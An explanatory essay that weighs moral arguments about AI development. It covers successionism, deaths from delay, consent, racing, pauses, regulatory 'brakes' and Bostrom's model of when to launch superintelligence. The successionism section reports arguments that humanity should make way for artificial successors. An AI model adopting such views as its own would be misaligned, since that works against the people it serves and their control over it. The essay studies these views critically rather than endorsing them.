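Even an intelligence explosion would help people only to the extent that a lack of intelligence was holding them back. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with everything else held constant, its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

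He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even these geniuses would face several limits:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and scientists often cannot plan one experiment until they have the results of another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from particle accelerators to choose between them.
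- Some systems are chaotic, which means that small errors grow rapidly. Far more computing power would extend a forecast only slightly.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what anyone may do. An aligned AI would not harm patients to finish a trial sooner.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

Most of these limits may loosen with time. A clever enough AI could help build a better accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold intelligence back at first, but less later. He also thinks AI will probably help build better AI, as Good predicted, but that this will affect the world less than people might imagine, because the same limits will still apply.

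Speeding up discovery helps less when testing and approval still take years. Consider a hypothetical drug that takes 10 years to reach patients: 3 for discovery and 7 for testing and approval. An AI that makes discovery ten times faster would cut the total to 7.3 years. If only discovery becomes *s* times faster, the total is 7 + 3/*s* years, which can never fall below 7.

| What changes | Discovery (years) | Testing and approval (years) | Total (years) |
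|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Discovery is 10 times faster | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Discovery is 100 times faster | 0.03 | 7 | 7.03 |
| Testing and approval are twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Discovery is 10 times faster, testing and approval twice as fast | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The first tenfold increase in the speed of discovery saves 2.7 years, and the second saves only about three months. Doubling the speed of testing and approval saves more time than making discovery instant. A government that wanted this drug sooner might therefore do better to reform clinical trials than to speed up AI.

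AI could also increase the number of new drugs, even if each still takes 7.3 years. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs each year and hospitals can test them all, ten times as many could eventually reach patients each year. If hospitals can only run as many trials as before, patients gain only if the new candidates are better than the old ones. Amodei relies on this difference between the speed of one project and the number of projects. He expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, partly because many discoveries can proceed in parallel, but he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year.

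Amodei also expects testing to get faster. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to measure an effect that small. When a treatment works very well, approval can be quick, as it was for the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months. If testing and approval took a year, the drug in the table would reach patients in 1.3 years. But a drug against ageing might need decades of testing, because researchers would have to wait to see whether people lived longer. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI could improve medicine is about whether its drugs would be more like those vaccines or like today's cancer drugs.

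Amodei argues that more intelligence would speed up discovery, and cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence. Scientists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in other organisms. He adds that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

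This evidence is weaker than it looks. We now know that CRISPR was worth pursuing, but in the 1980s it was one curiosity among many, and a cleverer scientist might have spent those 25 years on the others. Researchers who make one great discovery also get more money and better colleagues, which help them make the next. Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, describes his predictions as guesses. Drug trial results are a better test.

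### Understanding as a good in itself

Intelligence is useful as a tool, but many people also value what it lets them understand. Klotz acknowledges that general intelligence makes possible science, art, philosophy and moral reasoning, which may be worth having whether or not they help anyone survive.

To test that idea, imagine a sealed box that correctly answers every practical question. Its owner no longer needs to understand anything to stay healthy, repair a roof or win an argument. Many people would still want to know why the sky is dark at night. If they would choose to understand the world even without any practical benefit, they seem to value understanding for its own sake.

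People who seek understanding may value it for itself, or they may value only the pleasure of finding out. We could test this by offering them a drug that gives the same pleasure along with the false belief that they have understood. Someone who would refuse it cares about more than the pleasure. Their refusal wouldn't prove that understanding is good in itself, since people can value things that have no value, but it is the kind of evidence we usually rely on for claims about what makes a life go well.

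The thought experiment supports the value of understanding, not of intelligence. A slow student who grasps a proof understands it as well as a quick one. If an AI proves a theorem and nobody can follow the proof, people may be able to use the result, but they understand no more than before. On this view, more capable AI adds intrinsic value only if it helps people understand more, or if the AI itself can understand things in the way that matters, which may require consciousness.

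This is also a reason to count lost skill as a drawback of AI even when nobody is hurt. Doctors who can no longer recognise a disease have lost part of their understanding of the human body. How much they lose depends on how much understanding the skill involves. An AI that took over routine work could even leave people with more understanding overall, if they used the freed time to learn something deeper.

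Amodei doubts that people will find a task meaningless just because an AI can do it better. He might spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and it doesn't matter to him that other people are much faster. He may be right about motivation, but he chooses to cycle, whereas people learn many skills because a job or school requires them. If nobody asks them to learn a skill, they may never discover that they would enjoy it.

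### Whose intelligence counts

If understanding and happiness are good in themselves, they may be just as good in a machine, and a machine might have more of them. Some people conclude that AI should replace us. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. Torres thinks the label hides how many people want to replace our species, because many who want "posthumans" to take over reject AI successionism. They hope to become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers.

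Outright successionism seems to be uncommon, according to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), but it has prominent sympathisers. Elon Musk has described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for humanity, which he called a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer's main software.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a careful argument for the view:

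1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We could design them without ageing, cruelty and other human failings, so their lives would be much better than ours.
3. The Earth's resources are limited, and would do more good supporting these beings than supporting humans.
4. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when it costs us comparatively little, even if doing so changes who will exist.

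Shiller concludes that we should allow humanity to die out and leave our resources to artificial beings, but does not propose forcing anyone. People could have fewer children in each generation, and the last humans would have the artificial beings for company.

This argument depends little on intelligence. The successors would matter because their lives went well, so a brilliant machine that felt nothing would not matter on those grounds. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander also wants successors to be more than intelligent. He wants them to be conscious, separate individuals who are interested in art and philosophy. We can't assume that a more intelligent being would be morally better, either. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) considers how a conscious superintelligence might judge us, and explicitly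 does not assume that intelligence, consciousness and morality rise together.

Someone who holds a person-affecting view can reject premise 4, because the artificial beings would exist only if we chose to create them. Shiller answers that most of us think it wrong to damage the climate for our own small gain, even if the people who later suffer would not otherwise have been born. If we should not make the future worse for people whose existence depends on our choices, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make it better. But he allows that readers may instead take the argument's conclusion as a sign that one of his assumptions is false.

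*Eigenism* (2026) objects to premise 3 because it treats lives as interchangeable. The paper gives most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to their community. It measures this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member with what they add to a group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. If a community needs one translator, a thousand identical AI translators would share the credit that one would have had alone. This is a reason not to create huge numbers of copies. The rule protects humans less well, because an AI might also be irreplaceable, and a person too ill to contribute would have little weight unless being loved counts as a contribution.

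Another objection is that we are allowed to favour our own kind. *Why I am not a successionist* argues for a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets, even if they do so more slowly and produce less total value than AI would. Most parents would refuse to swap their child for a happier one. Shiller compares such loyalty to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison is hasty, because a parent can put their own child first without thinking that other children matter less. That kind of loyalty could justify keeping humanity going, but not mistreating conscious machines.

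Others think that what we should prefer hardly matters, because AI will take over anyway. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AI or people enhanced by AI will succeed us, and encourages people to be proud of these successors, as they might be of their children.

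Patel accepts the prediction, but he doesn't think seeing AIs as our offspring tells us whether to welcome them. Future Nazis would be human too, and nobody would be glad to hand them power. He says we should at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with their children. Sutton agrees that any change should be voluntary, but that is hard to reconcile with the change being inevitable, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

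A more moderate proposal would keep humans alive but let AI make the important decisions. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AIs could decide much better than we can on many important subjects, and fears that AIs might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century. This argument values intelligence as a means, so it depends on whose ends the decisions serve. Teslo asks how anyone could verify that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented to its rule. Even a benevolent AI would leave people as what she calls the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct.

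People could also welcome artificial minds without giving up their place to them, just as parents usually hope their children will outlive them but don't have to die to make room. The philosopher John Danaher argues that creating "artificial offspring" could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that lives like ours continue after we die.

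## Moral arguments for moving fast and for waiting

The dispute over how fast to develop AI is partly about how much moral weight to give people alive today and how much to give future generations. Someone can hope that human life continues long after they die and still think that people alive today should come first. People also disagree about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them, and about whether anyone may risk everybody's life without asking.

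### Deaths from delay

The moral case for speed begins with the people who are dying now:

1. About 170,000 people die every day.
2. A safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.
3. Each day of delay in building it therefore costs up to 170,000 lives.
4. Letting people die when one could have saved them is as bad as killing them.

Therefore, slowing AI down is as bad as killing up to 170,000 people a day.

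Bostrom needs only the first three steps because he argues that delay causes a loss, not that it is a crime, while Andreessen needs all four to compare delay with murder.

The figure of 170,000 deaths per day of delay is an upper limit. If AI would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of all deaths, a delay of *d* days leads to 170,000 × *f* × *d* additional deaths. With *f* at a quarter, a year's delay leads to about 15.5 million additional deaths instead of 62 million. The total is the same if the benefits arrive gradually, provided the delay pushes back the whole process equally. Unless AI stops ageing, someone it saves from cancer at 70 may still die of something else at 78.

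Nobody knows what *f* is. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI concern a future so vague that people can hardly check them now, and that this helps sustain attention and investment. That is a reason not to treat 170,000 lives lost a day as a known result of caution, but it doesn't favour caution over speed, because predictions of catastrophe are hard to check too.

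"Murder" is the wrong word because murderers normally intend to kill, and people who want to slow AI down don't want anyone to die of cancer. But a person can be badly at fault without intending a death, so the more serious issue is whether allowing harm is as bad as doing it. Most people think doing harm is worse. Someone who never gives to a malaria charity lets people die, but few would judge them as harshly as someone who poisons a well. Still, allowing harm can be terrible too, as when a man watches a toddler drown because he doesn't want to get his shoes wet.

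Who slows AI down also matters. A government that forbids other people to build AI comes closer to doing harm than a researcher who resigns from an AI company, because the researcher only stops helping, while the government prevents others from helping. Andreessen's charge is therefore stronger against a government than against a company that slows down by choice. But a ban may still be right if building AI would endanger other people. Drug regulators face this problem whenever they make patients wait for a trial to finish. Some patients die waiting, and the regulators' defence is that the trial protects others from a dangerous drug. That defence depends on the danger being real and on the wait reducing it.

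The distinction between doing and allowing harm tends to favour waiting, because a developer whose AI kills people has done harm, while one who waits has allowed it. In an invented example, speeding up AI saves 10 million people and causes 8 million expected deaths. That is the better choice if every death counts equally, but not if causing a death is more than 1.25 times as bad as failing to prevent one. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, reject giving extra weight to deaths one causes, because the victims die either way. Andreessen can agree with them, but he must then count each death that faster AI causes as equal to one that it prevents.

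### Present people and possible people

On the person-affecting view, a cure for ageing that arrives in 200 years is almost worthless, because everyone alive today will be dead. On the impersonal view it could still benefit an enormous number of people. It might seem that the impersonal view would make delay even worse, since so many future lives are at stake, but Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), drew the opposite conclusion:

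1. With very advanced technology, a vast population could live happily across the part of the universe that we can reach.
2. Each year of delay loses a year of those lives.
3. An existential catastrophe would lose all of them.
4. A year is a tiny part of the time available.
5. We should aim for the most expected well-being, counting possible people equally with actual ones.

Therefore, we should care far more about making technological development safe than about making it fast.

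Suppose that the future lasts a billion years and that each year has the same value. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the future's total value. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total, or 10 million years' worth, so it would be worth waiting up to 10 million years for that reduction. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a billion.

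This result depends heavily on the assumption that later years count as much as earlier ones. If each year counted for 1 percent less than the one before, a year's delay would reduce the total by about 1 percent. Many philosophers see no reason to value happiness less just because it comes later. But the chance that something else wipes us out first is a good reason to give later years less weight in an expected-value calculation.

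Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) assumes a 0.1 percent chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove this danger, delaying it by a year would reduce the future's expected value by about 0.1 percent, a million times the loss in Bostrom's simple case.

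| Who counts | What a year's delay costs them | Size of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | The 60 million or so who die in the year | 0.75 percent |
| Present and possible people | Exposure to other existential risks | 0.1 percent |
| Present and possible people | One year out of a billion | 0.0000001 percent |

Each percentage is also roughly the number of percentage points by which a year's delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks the required reduction, between 0.1 and 1 point a year, would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years of a slowdown, though no one has measured this. He also thinks Bostrom's recent calculations for people now alive use too high a death rate, 2.5 percent a year, which assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He seems to be right for a short delay, since fewer than 1 percent of people die in a given year,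 but the present population's death rate would rise as it aged.

Someone who accepts only the person-affecting view can dismiss *Astronomical Waste* by rejecting its fifth step. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people here "a morally glaring omission". In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström adds that many existing people care about future generations. If their interests include what happens after their death, extinction harms them beyond the years of life they lose. The person-affecting view then gives some weight to the long-term future, though only as much as living people do.

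The impersonal view also has an uncomfortable consequence. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. A leader who believed this might sacrifice millions of people for a gain in safety too small for anyone to detect. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally. He now has the same fear about Bostrom's newer calculations, which count only existing people and mostly favour speed. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work, and Häggström objects that someone may build a superintelligence before then. This objection is about what Bostrom chose to study first, and doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

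### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Surgeons, however, ask the patient first. Häggström makes informed consent a condition of going ahead:

1. Building superintelligence may kill everyone.
2. It is wrong to expose people to such a serious risk without their informed consent.
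3. Most people have not consented.

Therefore, nobody should build superintelligence until people have agreed to it.

The second step has to be limited to serious risks. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a rule against all such risks would forbid almost everything. Even a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is well beyond any risk we normally accept from strangers.

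If everyone must agree, one refusal among eight billion people could stop the project for good, even if all the others were desperate for a cure. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent amounts to a ban, "which even I might say is a bit much". He asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population.

Majority approval removes the individual veto, but it isn't the consent that surgeons ask for, because nine patients on a ward can't consent to an operation on the tenth. It is closer to how a country decides to build nuclear power stations, where the risk can't be limited to those who voted in favour. That is a respectable way to make a shared decision, but its authority comes from fair procedure, since the people who lose the vote haven't consented.

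A dying patient could object that she never consented to waiting either. If a majority votes for a long delay, she dies because of other people's decision. Häggström can answer that we need permission to do something dangerous to people, but not to refrain from it. His argument therefore relies on the same distinction between doing and allowing that counts against Andreessen, and a utilitarian who rejects that distinction will see no reason to make inaction the default.

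Consent matters even to utilitarians, because it is evidence of what people want. Häggström guesses that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, calculations that trade extra years against the chance of disaster misrepresent the preferences of the people they are supposed to benefit. A defender of these calculations could say that people would change their minds if they thought it through, but a developer who acted on that theory would be overruling billions of people for their own good.

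### The race with a less careful rival

Many people who would rather wait think that they can't afford to. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever we do.
2. The outcome will be worse if a less careful or more oppressive rival builds it first.
3. Slowing down makes it more likely that the rival will be first.

Therefore, we should not slow down.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, applies this to companies. Delays and careful monitoring cost money, and only a company with a lead can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. But a lead makes AI safer only if the company eventually uses it to slow down, so his argument supports staying ahead only for companies that intend to do that.

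The country that wins a race to AGI is often supposed to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with the values a supporter of racing might give to each outcome, then lower two of them.

| The country's choice | Value if the rival waits | Value if the rival races |
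|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original values, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a two-sided race because it adds dangers that alignment can't remove. For example, a country that fears domination might attack first, and AI that could locate hidden missile submarines might tempt one side to destroy the other's nuclear weapons. Racing also weakens safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Discovering that a model is dangerous also does little good if nobody is willing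 to stop.

Racing alone has less value because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead might not be enough, and a rival could shrink it by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the leader's data centre. A leader that used AI to improve AI very rapidly might gain a large lead but lose control of its own systems.

On these figures, though, racing is never the worse choice. It ties with waiting if the rival waits, and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 40 percent chance of racing if the country waits and an 80 percent chance if it races. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 on average, while racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4. These probabilities are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their values only as a ranking,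 but the example shows that their argument depends on the country's choice affecting the rival's. Without that effect, racing is the better choice. Joint safety research and other benefits of cooperation would strengthen the case for waiting by raising the value of waiting together above 3.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his example, extinction has a probability of 50 percent if our country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. We can assign a value of 1 to a world order led by our country and 0 to extinction. If the rival is rushing, being first is worth 0.5 and coming second is worth at most 0.4, so we should rush too. If the rival is waiting, rushing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world order, so waiting is better if we consider a shared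 order at least 56 percent as good as one we lead.

This is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either would settle for a hare if he expected the other to leave. Both do best by hunting the stag, and neither has a reason to leave if he trusts the other to stay. Countries in a stag hunt need reassurance, which inspections could provide, while countries in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties for cheating. But Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and won't want an agreement.

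Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who will race whatever happens. They think no rival is like that, and in 2025 they saw no real race to AGI between countries. Governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Evidence that a particular government had since begun to race would weaken their case.

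The race argument works best against a company or country that stops alone. It is much weaker against an agreement in which rivals stop together and can check on each other. *Open Thread 427*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that public debate rarely gets beyond the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Whether rivals would keep to such an agreement is a hard question, separate from whether one of them should stop alone.

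### A pause that becomes permanent

Some people would accept a short delay but fear that AI development would never start again. A pseudonymous writer, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues as follows:

1. In the short run, AI advances because investors keep spending more on it.
2. They spend more partly because of momentum, which a pause would destroy.
3. Once they had left, it would be hard to bring them back.
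4. Never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

Therefore, we should not pause now.

Katja Grace, a researcher who wants dangerous AI development stopped soon, thinks there is little risk that it would never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares this worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She presents this as a quick impression and admits that she may be missing something.

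Her reply is convincing about "forever". Investors might well leave, but computing power would keep getting cheaper. If a dollar kept buying 1.5 times as much computing power each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate it does now, the same computation would cost about 1/58 as much after ten years. Prices would probably fall more slowly without the AI boom, but restarting would still get cheaper, and more people could afford it.

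The argument about investors is better evidence for a pause of decades than for a permanent one, and how bad a pause of decades would be depends on whose interests count. For a 60-year-old who hopes for a cure for ageing, a 50-year pause is as bad as a permanent one. On the impersonal view, a 50-year pause loses about 5 percent of the future's expected value at Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 percent a year, which is serious but far less than losing everything.

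A pause might also outlast the danger for political reasons, because an agency powerful enough to stop AI research everywhere might not want to give up its power. An expiry date would help if people could enforce it. But many opponents of a pause also say that it could never hold, because someone would cheat. It is hard to press both objections at full strength, since widespread cheating would end the pause.

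Carlsmith agrees with wolajacy that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts that a permanent halt is possible. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a secret project with 10 percent of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. A pause might slow this improvement, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Even so, Carlsmith expects an agreement based on controlling computer chips to hold for a few years and perhaps somewhat longer, but not for many decades.

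### The case for building brakes

A country can acquire the ability to slow AI down before it decides whether to do so. Carlsmith compares this to building brakes, and argues for it as follows:

1. Making each new level of AI safe takes time.
2. In some realistic scenarios, AI will advance too quickly for safety work to keep up unless people restrain it.
3. In those scenarios, without restraint, AI will kill or disempower humanity.
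4. People can restrain AI in time only if they have prepared the means to do it.

Therefore, we should prepare them now.

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can still accept this argument, just as a car should have brakes even if it may never need to make an emergency stop. Carlsmith says that people who admit such scenarios are realistic but oppose all restraint are in effect planning to die if one of them happens.

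He wants developers to need approval at each new level of AI capability, rather than face a single long pause. To get it, they would give an independent regulator a detailed argument that the next step was safe. Governments already regulate aircraft this way, and aviation regulators can ground planes without building them. He is fairly hopeful about such rules within one country. Between rival countries, however, an inspector who understood an American model well enough to approve it might pass its secrets to China, where they could help a hidden project, so the leading country would have to risk its advantage to get its own work approved.

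Carlsmith also admits that restraint could do more harm than good:

- It could concentrate power, especially if governments merged all advanced AI work into one project or let one country enforce the rules by military force.
- Inspectors can find large data centres, but stopping people from inventing better methods could require frightening levels of surveillance.
- Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments.
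- Badly designed rules could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.
- Progress could build up during the pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it.
- People would go on dying, and other existential risks would continue.

Concentrated power is the most serious of these for the argument about brakes, since the ability to stop AI could be dangerous even if nobody used it to stop AI. Carlsmith replies that unrestrained AI could also concentrate power, in a company or a government, and that a slower pace would give societies more time to protect themselves. He does not estimate which effect is larger. His case is strong for modest preparations, such as tracking advanced chips and writing domestic safety rules, because they are useful in many scenarios and give nobody control of the world. It is weaker for anything that depends on a dominant army or constant surveillance.

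Some say rivals would never agree to restraint. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks people who believe they might build a machine that turns the world into a paradise, yet think it delusional to try to coordinate a slowdown. Carlsmith expects political attitudes to change as AI affects more people's lives, though he thinks an effort to coordinate could still fail.

He also criticises those on his own side who want a pause to last until there is something close to proof that AI is safe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 2 percent and another year of waiting would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points, while other existential risks add 0.1 percentage points a year. On those figures humanity is safer going ahead, even though a 2 percent chance of catastrophe is appalling. Anyone who follows Häggström would still want to ask people before going ahead.

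### Which disagreements are about facts

Each argument combines claims that evidence could settle with judgements that it could not.

| Argument | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from delay | How many deaths would AI prevent, and how soon? | Is letting people die as bad as killing them? |
| *Astronomical Waste* | How much does delay lower existential risk? | Do possible people count as much as actual ones? |
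| Informed consent | What would people accept if they understood the risk? | May a majority accept it on behalf of everyone? |
| The race | Would the rival slow down if we did? | How bad is a rival's victory compared with extinction? |
| Permanent pause | How hard would it be to start again? | Is a delay of decades almost as bad as forever? |
| Building brakes | How much power would restraint require? | How much freedom should people give up for safety? |

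People with different moral values can still agree on whether to delay AI. On Carlsmith's figures, someone who counts only existing people should accept another year's delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points, while someone who also counts possible people should accept it for any reduction above about 0.1 points. Both should wait if a year of safety work would lower the risk by 3 points, and neither should if it would lower it by only 0.05 points, so they disagree only when the reduction falls between the two thresholds.

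Safety researchers will probably make the easiest discoveries first, so each year of delay is likely to lower the risk less than the year before. The two might therefore agree to start a slowdown but disagree years later about when to end it.

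## When to launch superintelligence: Bostrom's model for people now alive

A slowdown should end when the deaths during another year of delay would do more harm than that year's safety work would do good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when that would be if we count only people alive today. He looks for the launch date that would maximize their life expectancy, then refines the model to include factors such as their quality of life. He leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

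### Surgery and the simple choice

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. If she refuses, she has a small chance of dying each day and will probably be dead within months. Surgery might kill her at once, or it might give her many more healthy years. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use, because a roulette player can avoid all danger by putting down the gun.

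Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He makes three assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. This is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30.
- If the launch succeeds, medicine cuts everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
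- If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. The probability of this is *x*.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The limit is this high because people would be risking 40 years of life for a chance at 1,400, which is 35 times as long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, they would have 60, and the limit would drop to 33 percent. If life in those 60 years were also twice as good as it is now, the limit would be 67 percent. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has yet shown that any treatment can keep a 90-year-old's risk of death as low as a 20-year-old's.

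### How long to wait for a safer launch

A patient can also put off surgery until a better surgeon is available. To include this option, Bostrom lets the risk of a failed launch fall as safety research advances. Call the yearly death rate *m*₀ before launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, so that *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The risk at any moment is *p*, and it falls at a rate *r*. Waiting a little longer then changes the average person's expected life in three ways, measured here in years of life per year of waiting:

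1. They live through the wait itself, which adds 1.
2. The launch becomes more likely to succeed, which adds *rp*/*m*₁.
3. They may die before the launch, which costs *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first two together exceed the third. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the stopping rule, which is to wait as long as

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom reaches the same rule by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. If the risk starts at *p*₀, the best time to launch is

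*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if that comes out negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. At first, each year of waiting adds about 75 years of expected life and subtracts 17.5. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to 19 percent, and the gain and the loss are equal at about 28 years each. By then, about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died. Even so, the average life expectancy at the start is about 910 years with this delay, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

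The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
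| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the top row, safety never improves, so waiting is pointless and the choice is again the simple one. When safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Carlsmith objects that 2.5 percent a year is too high for a short delay. With his figure of 0.75 percent, people who start at 50 percent risk and remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year should wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, by which time the risk would be 6 percent. The best wait is probably between the two, because the death rate would rise as people aged.

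Bostrom credits a simpler model that Binder published in 2021. Binder weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. The mathematics is almost the same as Bostrom's. If *m* is the yearly background risk of extinction, and a successful launch would end that risk, the best moment to launch is when *p* falls to *m*/(*m* + *r*).

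The main difference is whether the danger of waiting is a person's death or humanity's extinction. A person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year in Bostrom's model, but humanity's yearly chance of extinction is presumably much lower. In Binder's example it is 0.1 percent, and safety work again removes a tenth of the risk from launching each year, so humanity should wait until that risk is about 1 percent. This takes 38 years if the risk starts at 50 percent.

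The two rules differ more when safety research is slow. If the risk is now 50 percent and research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's rule favours launching at once, because most people alive today would die before the risk fell much. Under the same assumptions, Binder's rule favours waiting about 170 years.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

So far, a year of life has counted the same whenever it comes and however good it is. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The next table uses the example of a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

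| Change to the model | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts for about 3% less | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years bring diminishing returns | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious at first, because most of the benefit is centuries away, while they could die now. Adding the discount rate *ρ* to the denominator of the stopping rule gives (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*).

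If life after launch would be much better, discounting instead favors launching sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. But the prospect of a better life can only bring the launch forward so far, because it also makes it more important not to die in the attempt. In the example, even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people should still wait about three and a half years, until the risk fell to 34 percent.

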